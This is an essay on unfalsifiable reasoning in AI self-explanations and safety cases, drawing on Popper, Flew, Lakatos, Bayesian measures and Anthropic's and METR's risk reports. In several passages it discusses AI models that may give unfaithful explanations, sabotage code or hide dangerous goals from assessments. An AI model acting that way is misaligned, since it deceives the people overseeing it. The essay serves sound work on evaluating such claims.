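# Detecting unfalsifiable reasoning in AI explanations and safety cases

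## Explanations, safety cases and claims that fit every result

An explanation or a safety argument is unfalsifiable when its author could reconcile it with any observation. This matters in AI because outsiders depend on the explanations language models generate for their answers and on developers' arguments that their systems are safe, and they can rarely check either for themselves.

In a simple imaginary case of this fault, a developer sends its new model 200 requests for help with making a weapon. The model refuses all of them, and the developer announces that the model is safe. Given the same requests, a later version complies with 12, but a separate filter blocks those replies before they reach anyone. The developer announces that the failures show the safeguards working, so the model is safe.

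The second announcement is reasonable on its own, since catching 12 bad replies out of 12 is some reason to trust the filter. But the developer took both refusal and compliance as evidence that the model was safe. If the filter had missed all 12 replies, the developer would probably have called that safe too, because testing had found the problem before release. If every result leads to "safe", the developer could have written the conclusion before running the test, and a reader learns nothing about the model from it.

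Between the announcements, the claim changed from saying that the model refuses to saying that the model and a filter together let nothing harmful out. A test could count against either claim. The same 200 requests would have been a real test if the developer had picked one claim beforehand and said that a single unblocked reply would stop the release. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this demand that a claim rule something out.

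### What counts as a model's explanation

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Users of the leading commercial models mostly can't read it. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers who use its Claude models, that no setting returns the raw text. Programmers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they have to request it. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and offers a summary on request. A model can also write an explanation after answering, when a user asks for its reasons. Researchers call a model's own account of its answer a self-explanation, whether it comes before or after the answer.

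A chain of thought can omit what led the model to its answer. A summary can repeat that omission and also misreport the chain of thought. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users can't check this because they receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form. When a model explains an answer after giving it, it may just be building a case for that answer, which is one form of post-hoc rationalization.

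All of these explanations can be judged on faithfulness, the degree to which they report what actually produced the answer, and on plausibility, how convincing they look. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, describes a component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text to go with another model's decision. The component learns to sound like the people who wrote its examples, so its text can be plausible without being faithful to how the other model decided. On their account, the worst case might be a judge who sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation beside it, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

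*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing whether or not the model was correct. It objects to pursuing plausibility at all, arguing that people want to understand a decision, not be talked into it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) applies the distinction to language models' self-explanations and warns that the demand for friendly interfaces may be making them more plausible but less faithful. When the answer is wrong, a faithful explanation is much more useful than a merely plausible one, since the reader can see where the model made its mistake.

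Plausible explanations can also have the fault from the opening example. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and cites the applicant's frequent changes of job. If it had advised approval, it could have cited the same changes as a sign of rising pay, and that explanation would have sounded just as plausible. If the explanation for the refusal is faithful, an otherwise identical application without the job changes should fare better, and someone can test this by submitting one.

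Researchers have run many checks of this sort, but the checks are less straightforward than they sound. Nobody can observe the decision directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) list several ways the assumptions fail. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and deleting a comma can change an answer. A model may also keep predicting a text's sentiment after the experimenter has removed every word that expressed sentiment.

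In that last case, the unchanged prediction counts against the explanation if the explanation cited the missing words. A defender can reply that the model fell back on its general knowledge when the words were missing, and that the explanation was true of the original text. This may be correct, but a defender could say it whenever removing the cited words leaves the prediction unchanged. Anyone who makes this reply should therefore also propose a test that could show it to be wrong.

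Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude instead from these difficulties that people should treat a self-explanation as an argument to weigh, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. A doctor who reads the clinical evidence for and against each diagnosis can use it regardless of what happened inside the model. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the first position. Treating a self-explanation as an argument seems right mainly when the reader can check every step without the model's help.

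### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It differs from a folder of test results in that its author has to explain why the results are enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched one for a general-purpose model that anyone with a free account can use. Simplified and slightly rearranged, it makes a small tree:

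- Top claim: the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
  - Argument: the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tries.
    - Claim: to cause such harm, a model would need certain dangerous capabilities. Evidence: a study of the risks and a consultation with experts.
    - Claim: this model lacks those capabilities. Evidence: test results and a report from outside testers who tried to draw them out.
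    - Claim: a year of better prompting and tools will not supply them. Evidence: a forecast from past trends.
- Scope: this model, with this kind of access and these safeguards. The case allows for a stated amount of later improvement, and once the model exceeds it the developer must write a new case.

No test can observe a rate of one in ten million per year, so the top claim depends almost entirely on the argument that connects it to the evidence. Spelling out that argument is therefore important, and it also makes the lower claims easier to refute. If testers find one of the dangerous capabilities, the claim that the model lacks them is false and the top claim loses its support. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt some part of the tree a defeater. The developer in the opening example could still cite its filter, but it would have to write a different tree, with a claim about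 the filter and evidence for that claim, and a reviewer could compare the two trees. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer by treating the system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it isn't.

### From nuclear plants to AI companies

The practice grew up in British heavy industry, largely in response to accidents. In 1957 a plutonium-production pile at Windscale caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the same industry in 1965. Elsewhere, assurance usually meant following design rules. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led critics to complain that this gave companies no incentive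 to examine the safety of the whole system. On 6 July 1988 the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry followed, and according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the offshore safety case regulations of 1992 carried out some of the inquiry's main recommendations.

Safety cases have long had critics. Safety engineers call a case "paper safety" when a company writes it to confirm what it has already decided, which is the same problem as in the opening example. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

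AI developers began adopting safety cases in 2024. Buhl and colleagues published their proposal that year, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues think much of the original method was lost in the process. In aviation, they argue, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions starting long before the test flights, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue at release that nobody has found a problem. That is reassuring only to the extent that the search was likely to find a problem if one existed.

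*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a later, full-length example. It examined misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, and concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe in this way was very low but not fully negligible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed beforehand, when they were only estimating it. This is candid, but it removes one way the report could fail. A case with a numerical objective fails if the evidence doesn't show that the objective is met, whereas an estimate with no threshold can only be too high or too low, and "very low" is vague enough that people could easily disagree about which.

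In February 2026 Anthropic added such reports, with provisions for outside review, to its policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), contains a recognisable tree. To argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently, Anthropic makes three claims: its current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals, its assessment found none, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Anthropic does not consider any one of these claims sufficient on its own.

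Anthropic bases its claim about training methods partly on track record. It says this argument holds only if many people have used a predecessor without significant warning signs, and if that predecessor had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. Anthropic adds that it could not use the same reasoning to declare all its future models safe. A reader can therefore name facts that would undermine the argument, such as a large jump in capability from one model to the next.

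By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident, for that reason, in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones. Such a test gives much the same result whether the new model is slightly or far stronger, so the result fits either case even if nobody is being evasive.

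### False, unproven, vague and dishonest claims

People often call a claim unfalsifiable when it has a different problem, which needs a different remedy. For example, "This model never gives instructions for making a weapon" is about as falsifiable as a claim can be, because a single tester who gets such instructions shows that it is false.

An unproven claim may well be true. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. Better evidence could still show the claim to be true or false. Criticism of this kind can also have an effect. METR (2026) published an updated review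 alongside the original to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

"The model is robust" is vague because it leaves out whom the model is robust against and how often. Vague claims are easy to fit to any result, and a definition usually fixes this. But a clear claim can also be unfalsifiable. For example, no observation could count for or against the claim that "the model has a secret aim that will never affect its behaviour or leave any trace inside it".

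Dishonesty is a different problem from unfalsifiability. A developer who counts 12 failures and reports none has lied, but anyone with the test logs can refute the report. The developer in the opening example might sincerely believe both announcements.

### Wording and conduct

Some claims fit every result because of their wording. "The model is safe when people use it properly" is one of these if "properly" turns out to mean any use that ends without harm. Other claims can be proved wrong at first, but come to fit every result because of how their author responds to failures. "The model does not help people make weapons" is testable until the developer dismisses one failure because the prompt was unrealistic, the next because the recipe lacked a step, and a third because the information was already on the internet. Any of these answers might be right. The claim's wording doesn't reveal the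 pattern, so someone has to follow the claim through several bad results and see whether the developer ever counts any of them against it.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. So the rating can move in a direction the company doesn't want. This is stronger evidence that the rating is testable if an outsider could have predicted which incidents would change it, and by how much. A developer that decides after each incident how far to move the rating can still keep it more or less where it likes.

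## What it means for a claim to be falsifiable

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) distinguished the wording of a claim from the conduct of its defenders, and he applied the word "falsifiable" only to the wording. He thought conduct needed separate rules because he accepted that a determined defender can save any claim from refutation.

### What a claim must forbid

The definition rests on what Popper called basic statements. A basic statement reports one observable event at one place and time, such as "at noon on Tuesday this model gave a tester a recipe for nerve gas". It doesn't have to be true. The full set contains every such report that anyone could conceivably make, including many that contradict one another. A theory divides this set in two: the statements that contradict it, which Popper called its potential falsifiers, and the statements that it permits. If B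 is the set of basic statements and T is the theory, the potential falsifiers are

F(T) = { b in B : b contradicts T }

and T is falsifiable when F(T) has at least one member.

The claim "This model refuses every request for help with a weapon" is falsifiable because it is inconsistent with a report that the model granted such a request on Tuesday. It is consistent with a report that the model refused a tester on Wednesday, but it doesn't predict that report, since there may have been no such request that day. Popper's example of an unfalsifiable statement is "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which is consistent with any report of tomorrow's weather.

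Popper rejected a simpler definition, on which a theory would qualify if people could derive statements about particular events from it, because empty theories also meet that definition. For example, "every occurrence has a cause" and "a catastrophe is occurring here" together imply that this catastrophe has a cause. That is a statement about a particular event, yet no event could contradict the theory that every occurrence has a cause. "Every failure makes the system safer" can work in the same way if "safer" has no definition. A developer can apply it to a dozen incidents and appear to have explained them all.

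Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to distinguish the claims of empirical science from other claims. He denied that unfalsifiable claims were meaningless or worthless, and he thought some, such as early speculation about atoms, had helped science advance.

### Logic, practice and the rules against evasion

*Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper, 1983) describes falsifiability as "a purely logical affair". A claim is falsifiable if it rules out an event that somebody could conceivably observe, even if nobody has the instruments, access or time to observe it. A claim about an unreleased model can therefore be falsifiable even when outsiders have no way to run the model. They would need access to test the claim, and rewording it wouldn't help.

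Popper held that refuting a theory takes an effect that others can reproduce, not just a few stray observations. This requirement suits laws of nature better than claims about language models, whose answers vary between runs. If a model produces a recipe once in a thousand attempts, a second tester may well fail to get it. That one output still refutes the claim that the model never produces recipes, provided that others can inspect the log and confirm that it is genuine.

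Popper conceded that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because its defenders can always find a way to avoid refutation. He listed four such ways and proposed a rule against each. The safety examples here are invented.

| Way out | How it might look in a safety argument | Popper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add an assumption | "The model complied only because the test server had a fault." | Accept the addition only if the claim now forbids more than before. |
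| Change a definition | "By 'harmful' we meant harmful in the hands of a beginner." | Treat the result as a new claim and examine it afresh. |
| Doubt the tester | "Those testers were careless." | Accept a repeatable test unless a counter-experiment goes against it. |
| Doubt the critic's grasp of the theory | "Someone will eventually show that this result fits our theory." | Disregard the promise. |

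Popper's example of a good addition to a theory was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. It made atomic theory stricter by forbidding many arrangements of electrons. Unlike such an addition, an ad hoc rescue is a change made only to save a claim from a failed prediction, and it yields no new testable prediction.

The same excuse can be an ad hoc rescue or a testable claim, depending on what the developer adds to it. A developer who only blames a server fault has made an ad hoc rescue. If the developer adds that the fault affected only requests sent between two and three o'clock, and that the model will refuse the same prompts on a repaired server, anyone with access can check this by rerunning the prompts. Popper did allow small assumptions about single events, such as an error in a measurement that nobody can repeat.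 Making such an assumption seems reasonable once or twice, but not after every bad result.

Popper also held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Otherwise, favourable observations give a theory no real support. Revision conditions apply the same requirement to safety arguments. A revision condition is an observation, named in advance, that would make the author withdraw or change a claim.

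### The invisible gardener

The philosopher Antony Flew went further than Popper and concluded that a sentence compatible with everything has no content. He was writing about religious belief, and he opened the symposium *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971) with a parable. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers grow among weeds. One says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he says the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds but still detect nobody, so he says the gardener also cannot be touched, has no scent and makes no sound. The other explorer asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

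Flew's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to deny its opposite.
2. Whatever would count against the assertion, or would make the speaker withdraw it, belongs to the meaning of that opposite.
3. Anyone who knows what the opposite means knows, near enough, what the assertion means.
4. So a sentence that denies nothing also asserts nothing.
5. Sophisticated believers seem to accept no possible event as showing that God does not love us. When a child is dying of cancer, they may add that God's love is not merely human love.
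6. After enough such qualifications, "God loves us" has stopped asserting anything.

One weakness is in the second step, because a sentence can deny something that nobody could observe. For example, "Somewhere there is a chemical element that nobody has discovered" denies that chemists have found every element. That sentence has a clear meaning, but no failed search would force anyone to withdraw it.

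Basil Mitchell, another contributor, had a different objection to the same step, which was that Flew had not distinguished evidence that counts against a belief from evidence that makes someone give it up. Mitchell pointed out that believers do count suffering as evidence against God's love, which is why theologians have a problem of evil, but they don't treat it as decisive.

His own parable is set in an occupied country. A partisan meets a stranger who says he secretly commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. The partisan is deeply impressed and agrees. Later, people sometimes see the stranger helping the resistance and sometimes see him in a police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan goes on believing in him and refuses to say what would change his mind.

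Mitchell thought the partisan's trust could be reasonable under certain conditions. The partisan had a reason for it in the first place, feels the full force of the evidence against it, and doesn't redefine "on our side" to cover handing over patriots. Mitchell contrasted him with R. M. Hare's lunatic, who believes that all Oxford dons want to murder him and takes every kindly don as proof of their cunning. Nothing counts even slightly against the lunatic's belief. Hare agreed with Flew that such a belief asserts nothing, but argued that it still matters a good deal whether one holds it, since the lunatic and his friends will behave very differently around dons.

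Mitchell's distinction seems right, and it is useful well outside theology. People hold many sensible beliefs without being able to name a single event that would make them give those beliefs up, and evidence can make a belief less likely without refuting it. But the parable is less helpful to a developer, because the partisan refuses to test the stranger, and the next people the stranger hands over may be the partisan's friends, who had no part in his decision to trust. A developer who asks the public to rely on a system also exposes other people to the risk that this trust is misplaced, so they can fairly ask what would change the developer's mind.

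How long can the partisan go on explaining away the uniform before it becomes silly? Mitchell thought nobody could say in advance.

### Why no claim faces a test alone

The partisan has room for manoeuvre because "he is on our side" doesn't predict anything without help. To expect the stranger never to hand over patriots, one must also assume that a resistance leader would never do so to protect his cover. A further assumption of this kind, needed to derive a prediction from a claim, is an auxiliary assumption. The general pattern is:

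- From T together with A₁, A₂, … Aₙ, it follows that O will happen.
- O does not happen.
- Therefore at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, we can't tell from logic alone which of the assumptions behind it is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about physics in 1906. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all human knowledge, arguing that people can keep any statement if they change enough of the others. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem–Quine thesis.

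Suppose a developer claims that its model does not sabotage the code it writes. The developer has the model do 500 programming tasks and predicts that reviewers will find no planted flaws, but they report three. The prediction also depended on the reviewers' ability to tell a planted flaw from an honest mistake, so the developer can keep the claim by arguing, perhaps correctly, that the reviewers misjudged the three flaws. If the reviewers had found no planted flaws, a critic could likewise have argued that they missed some.

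Testing is still useful, because people can often test the auxiliary assumption separately. Someone could give the reviewers a mixture of code with ordinary mistakes and code with deliberately planted flaws, and see whether they can tell which is which. If they can, the excuse is much weaker. Popper argued similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that every test takes some background knowledge for granted and that nobody can be certain of blaming the right part, but he expected repeated tests to show which part is wrong. He also wanted theorists to state their systems precisely enough that nobody could add a new assumption unnoticed. Likewise, if a developer writes down its assumptions about the reviewers before the test, it has to make any later changes to them openly.

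### Judging a series of revisions

Imre Lakatos took the argument further in 1970. He argued that if scientists can always protect a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, it makes little sense to judge the theory at a single moment. He proposed judging the whole series of versions, which he called a research programme. Scientists working in a programme keep a hard core of claims fixed and respond to failed predictions by changing a "protective belt" of other assumptions around it. Lakatos accepted this practice, but asked whether each change predicted something new and whether any of those predictions came true. He called a programme degenerating if its changes only accounted for facts that other people had already found.

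In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that there was an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to where he had predicted. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Norton (2025) recounts in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that astronomers never found Vulcan, and that Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's motion without it. Although the Vulcan proposal was wrong, neither proposal was ad hoc, because astronomers could test both by looking for the planet where Le Verrier predicted it would be.

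Dowsing is the practice of searching for underground water with a stick. By the early twentieth century, physics had ruled out any force that could move the stick. Norton describes how the physicist William Barrett responded in 1911 by suggesting that dowsers were clairvoyant. This removed the objection from physics, but it didn't predict any case in which dowsers would succeed where they had previously failed.

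Lakatos's standard partly answers Mitchell's question about when persistence becomes silly. The partisan's excuses look better if they lead him to expect something that his friends do not, such as that the patriots in the stranger's custody will escape within the week. But Lakatos set no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, and he allowed that people may reasonably stay with one if they admit its poor record. Physicists can wait a few decades to see how a programme turns out, but a developer that must decide by Friday whether to release a model has to judge by the record so far.

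### Testable nonsense

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, attacked attempts to separate science from non-science by a test like Popper's. His main objection is that Popper's criterion counts nonsense as science. Flat-Earthers, astrologers and builders of perpetual motion machines all qualify, he argued, so long as they will name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. Even a crank claim that has failed its tests counts as scientific, because failing them shows that it was testable.

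Laudan slightly altered Popper's criterion, which concerns what a statement forbids and not what its supporters would admit. His objection still applies to the original criterion. Norton notes that the flat-Earth maps of the nineteenth century put the North Pole at the centre of a disc, which makes distances in the far south much too long. The theory was falsifiable because sailors could check these distances, but it was also preposterous because centuries of measurements already contradicted it.

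Popper could reply that he never offered falsifiability as a reason to believe anything. Laudan would answer that this makes it useless for deciding what to believe, which is what people want it for. A claim's meaning determines whether it is testable, but Laudan wanted people to argue about whether it deserves belief, which depends on how it has fared against the evidence. He applied this to personal attitudes in a footnote, where he commended willingness to change one's mind but doubted that it settles whether a belief is well founded. So a developer could publish an admirable list of conditions for revising a claim that has almost no evidence to support it.

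Norton keeps a smaller role for falsifiability, treating its absence as a symptom. If nothing could refute a claim, either no evidence bears on it or its supporters keep evading the evidence that does, and both possibilities deserve a closer look. He warns against using the charge to win an argument quickly, since opponents can easily answer it. The US National Academy of Sciences said in 1999 that nobody could meaningfully test creation science. Creationists then challenged biologists to describe how evolution could have produced the rotating motor that drives some bacteria. The Academy described such a pathway in 2008 and, in Norton's view, thereby treated the doctrine as testable after all.

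Pigliucci counts demarcation among the questions that philosophers still actively debate, while Boudry, in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, describes a growing consensus that no "silver bullet" separates science from the rest. For readers of safety arguments, Laudan and Norton seem right on the main point, which is that falsifiability makes a claim testable but the evidence still has to come from the tests.

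### Three hard cases

The claim "some input makes this model fail" is easy to prove, since one bad reply is enough, but very hard to refute, since even a million good replies don't rule it out. Popper classed claims that something exists, with no limit on where or when, as unfalsifiable because nobody can search the whole world. Inputs to a model, however, have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and someone could in principle try them all if the model always answered the same input in the same way. But a model that recognises 100,000 different word-pieces has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 pieces, which is far too many to test.

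It would be odd to fault a critic for claiming "some input makes this model fail" just because the claim is unfalsifiable. Its opposite, "no input makes this model fail", is falsifiable but much less likely to be true. Anyone who wants to test the critic's claim can ask for a version with limits, such as "a skilled tester will find a failure within ten hours". Popper described a similar case in chemistry, where searches for element 72 failed until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties, which gave chemists something definite to look for.

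Claims about probability caused Popper more trouble. Suppose a developer says that the chance of a harmful reply is below one in a million per request. Strictly, no set of results contradicts this. Fifty harmful replies in a row would be fantastically improbable, but they would not be impossible. Popper concluded that people have to decide to treat sufficiently improbable results as forbidden. The developer might agree beforehand to withdraw the claim after any result so bad that it had less than a 1% chance of occurring at the claimed limit. If the requests are independent, a model that fails exactly once per million requests on average has these chances over a test of one million:

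- one or more failures: 63%
- four or more: 1.9%
- five or more: 0.4%

The claim forbids nothing until that rule is added, and then it forbids five failures. The 1% threshold is a choice, and a stricter or looser one would change which results the claim forbids.

A model that fails once in a thousand requests, rather than once in a million as claimed, would still have an 82% chance of getting through 200 test requests without a failure. Testers would need about three million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model that fails once in a million.

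Popper also ruled out explaining a repeatable effect as an accumulation of accidents. Without this rule, he pointed out, one could explain even gravity as a long run of coincidences. If the same prompt makes a model fail day after day, the developer can't keep calling the failure a one-in-a-million case.

The last case is a claim that may be true but that nobody can check. Say a developer kept no logs yesterday and states that the model answered every user safely. The statement rules out many events that a user could have seen, so it is falsifiable in Popper's sense. But if the users are unknown and the conversations are gone, no one can now find out whether it is true. Norton gives a more extreme example, universes that exist alongside ours and never affect it, for which there could never be any evidence. Suspicions about aims that a model hides from every test can also be uncheckable in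 this way.

A claim that can't be checked may still be true. For most of its history, atomic theory described things too small for anyone to detect, and Norton thinks it would have been clumsy to dismiss it along with seance spirits. But the mere possibility that a claim is true is a poor reason to rely on it. The developer can't recover past conversations, but it can start keeping logs now and make the same claim about future conversations, which could then be checked.

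### Questions to put to a claim

A reader can turn these arguments into questions for the author of any explanation or safety argument:

1. What would you expect never to see if this is true? The answer should be specific enough that a stranger would recognise the event.
2. Who could make that observation, and do they have the access to make it?
3. What have you seen so far that counts against the claim? Mitchell's partisan could answer this one, and Hare's lunatic could not.
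4. What else had to be true for your test to mean anything, and has anyone checked those assumptions separately?
5. When you last changed the claim after a bad result, what did the new version forbid that the old one allowed?
6. If the claim is about a rate, which result would have made you withdraw it, and did you decide that before the test?
7. How has the claim done in the tests that people have actually run? A flat-Earther could give a good answer to the first question and would have to give a bad one here.

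## How to measure what a claim rules out

Two falsifiable claims can differ greatly in how much they rule out. Suppose one forecaster predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the 3rd, the 4th and the 7th. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, borrow this example from the psychologist Paul Meehl and count the possibilities. A 30-day month has about a billion patterns of wet and dry days. The first forecast fits 4,060 of them and the second fits only one, so most people would be much more impressed if the second came true.

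Counting works here because each forecast either allows a pattern or rules it out. But most claims about AI systems only make some results more likely than others, without ruling any out, so comparing them requires probabilities.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If H is the claim and E the evidence, and the upright bar means "if", Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

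P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The same calculation can compare two rival explanations, in which case statisticians usually call the ratio a Bayes factor.

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, and outcome 7 occurs. Explanation A gave outcome 7 a probability of 0.9 and split the other 0.1 equally among the remaining nine. Explanation B gave every outcome 0.1. The evidence therefore favours A by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. If one of the two must be true, someone who was 50% confident in A before the experiment should now be 90% confident, and someone who was 1% confident should now be about 8% confident.

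If outcome 4 had occurred instead, the result would have favored B by 9 to 1, because A gives that outcome a probability of only 0.011. But a result can favor B over A only when A's prediction fails, since B gives every outcome the same probability.

When the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence makes no difference. By this measure, a claim is unfalsifiable if its ratio stays at 1 whatever happens. The measure also handles the claims about rates that troubled Popper. If a model is said to give harmful replies at a rate of one in a million, fifty harmful replies in a row would be so much more likely at almost any higher rate that nobody could reasonably keep believing the claim.

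### Conservation of expected evidence

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. An evil life proved a woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. If she was afraid in prison she was guilty, and if she was calm she was guilty too. Eliezer Yudkowsky retells this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and argues that such reasoning breaks a law of probability. The law starts from the fact that E either happens or doesn't:

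P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

Since P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, P(H) is also equal to P(H) P(E) + P(H) P(not E). Subtracting this from both sides gives:

0 = (P(H | E) − P(H)) P(E) + (P(H | not E) − P(H)) P(not E)

Each bracket is the change in belief that one result would produce. If both results are possible and neither would lower belief in H, neither bracket is negative, so the terms can add up to zero only if both brackets are zero. A result can therefore strengthen a claim only if the other result would weaken it.

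The law also constrains the size of the changes. Say a developer is 80% confident that its model is safe and gives the model a 90% chance of passing a test. If a pass would raise its confidence to 85%, a failure has to lower it to 35%.

What about the developer in the opening example, who took both refusals and blocked replies as good news? That can be consistent, because there was another possible result, in which a harmful reply gets past the filter. Suppose the developer starts at 80% again:

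| Result | Chance beforehand | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses everything | 60% | 85% |
| The model complies, but the filter blocks every reply | 30% | 82% |
| A harmful reply gets out | 10% | 44% |

The 44% follows from the other numbers. If the developer would also have dismissed an escaped reply, it can't claim the small gains in the other rows. An outsider can't tell this from one announcement, just as someone at a single witch trial would have heard only one branch of the argument. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance. The law also applies only to a fixed claim, and the developer had changed its claim between the announcements.

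Researchers can use the same law to check a language model's reasoning without knowing the right answer. If a model's confidence reliably grows in whichever direction it started, an observer can predict the change before reading the reasoning, which shouldn't be possible. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason about forecasting questions, posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read the reasoning and scored the confidence it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line:

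change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

M should be close to zero for a reasoner who obeys the law. It was positive in 51 of the 54 setups that used chain-of-thought reasoning. On the forum posts it averaged 0.103, which means that a model starting 50 percentage points higher than another also moved about 5 points further upwards at each step. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced M.

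A positive M can reflect stubbornness, but a model that starts out too cautious and then becomes more confident would also produce one. Such a model should forecast well, though, and He and colleagues found that the setups with larger violations made worse forecasts. The six models are now old, and the experiment tested only how they reason on their own, not how they respond to evidence they look up.

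### The price of flexibility

People who hold a flexible explanation often reply that it fitted the result perfectly well. To see what is wrong with this, add explanation C to the ten-outcome example. C has a dial with ten settings. At each setting it gives the matching outcome a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest among the others. Once outcome 7 has occurred, C's defender turns the dial to 7 and gets exactly as good a fit as A. But nobody had set the dial beforehand. If all ten settings were equally plausible, the probability of outcome 7 under C was:

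(1/10 × 0.9) + (9/10 × 0.1/9) = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1

That is no better than B, and A still wins by 9 to 1. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. It is the probability of the data under each version of a hypothesis, weighted by how plausible that version was before the data came in. For a dial θ that turns smoothly, the sum becomes an integral:

p(x | H) = ∫ p(x | θ, H) p(θ | H) dθ

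A safety argument has this kind of adjustable parameter whenever its author can choose among several interpretations of a result after seeing it. The author can avoid the penalty for this flexibility by choosing an interpretation before seeing the result.

Van Dongen and colleagues work through an invented medical trial with 20 patients on each of two treatments. Under a vague hypothesis, treatment A succeeds less than half the time and treatment B more than half. Under a specific one, A's success rate is between 20% and 30% and B's is between 70% and 80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows every pair of success rates. If A helps 5 patients and B helps 15, which fits both hypotheses, the Bayes factor is 3.89 for the vague hypothesis and 16.53 for the specific one. With only four patients per treatment, the specific hypothesis still has a Bayes factor of 4.37, higher than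 the vague one has with 20 per treatment.

This Bayes factor equals fit divided by complexity. Complexity is the share of all the possibilities that a hypothesis allowed before the trial, and fit is the share of belief that falls within those possibilities after the trial. The vague hypothesis allowed 25% of the possibilities, and its fit is about 97%. Fit can't exceed 100%, so the vague hypothesis's Bayes factor could never have gone above 4, however many patients the researchers recruited. The specific hypothesis allowed 1%, so its ceiling was 100, but it would have done much worse if the success rates had fallen outside that 1%.

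### Severe tests

The statistician George Barnard pointed out that every hypothesis has a rival, which is that things had to turn out the way they did. Under "it had to be 7", outcome 7 has a probability of 1, higher than even under explanation A. A Bayesian can answer that "it had to be 4" and eight similar claims were just as plausible beforehand. Anyone who divides their belief equally among all ten claims gives outcome 7 a probability of only 0.1.

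The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks this answer misses the real problem, which is that someone who invents a hypothesis after seeing the result will find one that fits whatever happened. She calls a test severe if it would very probably have exposed a claim's error if the claim were false. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two requirements for data to support a claim. The claim must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would have agreed less well if it were false. "It had to be 7" meets only the first requirement.

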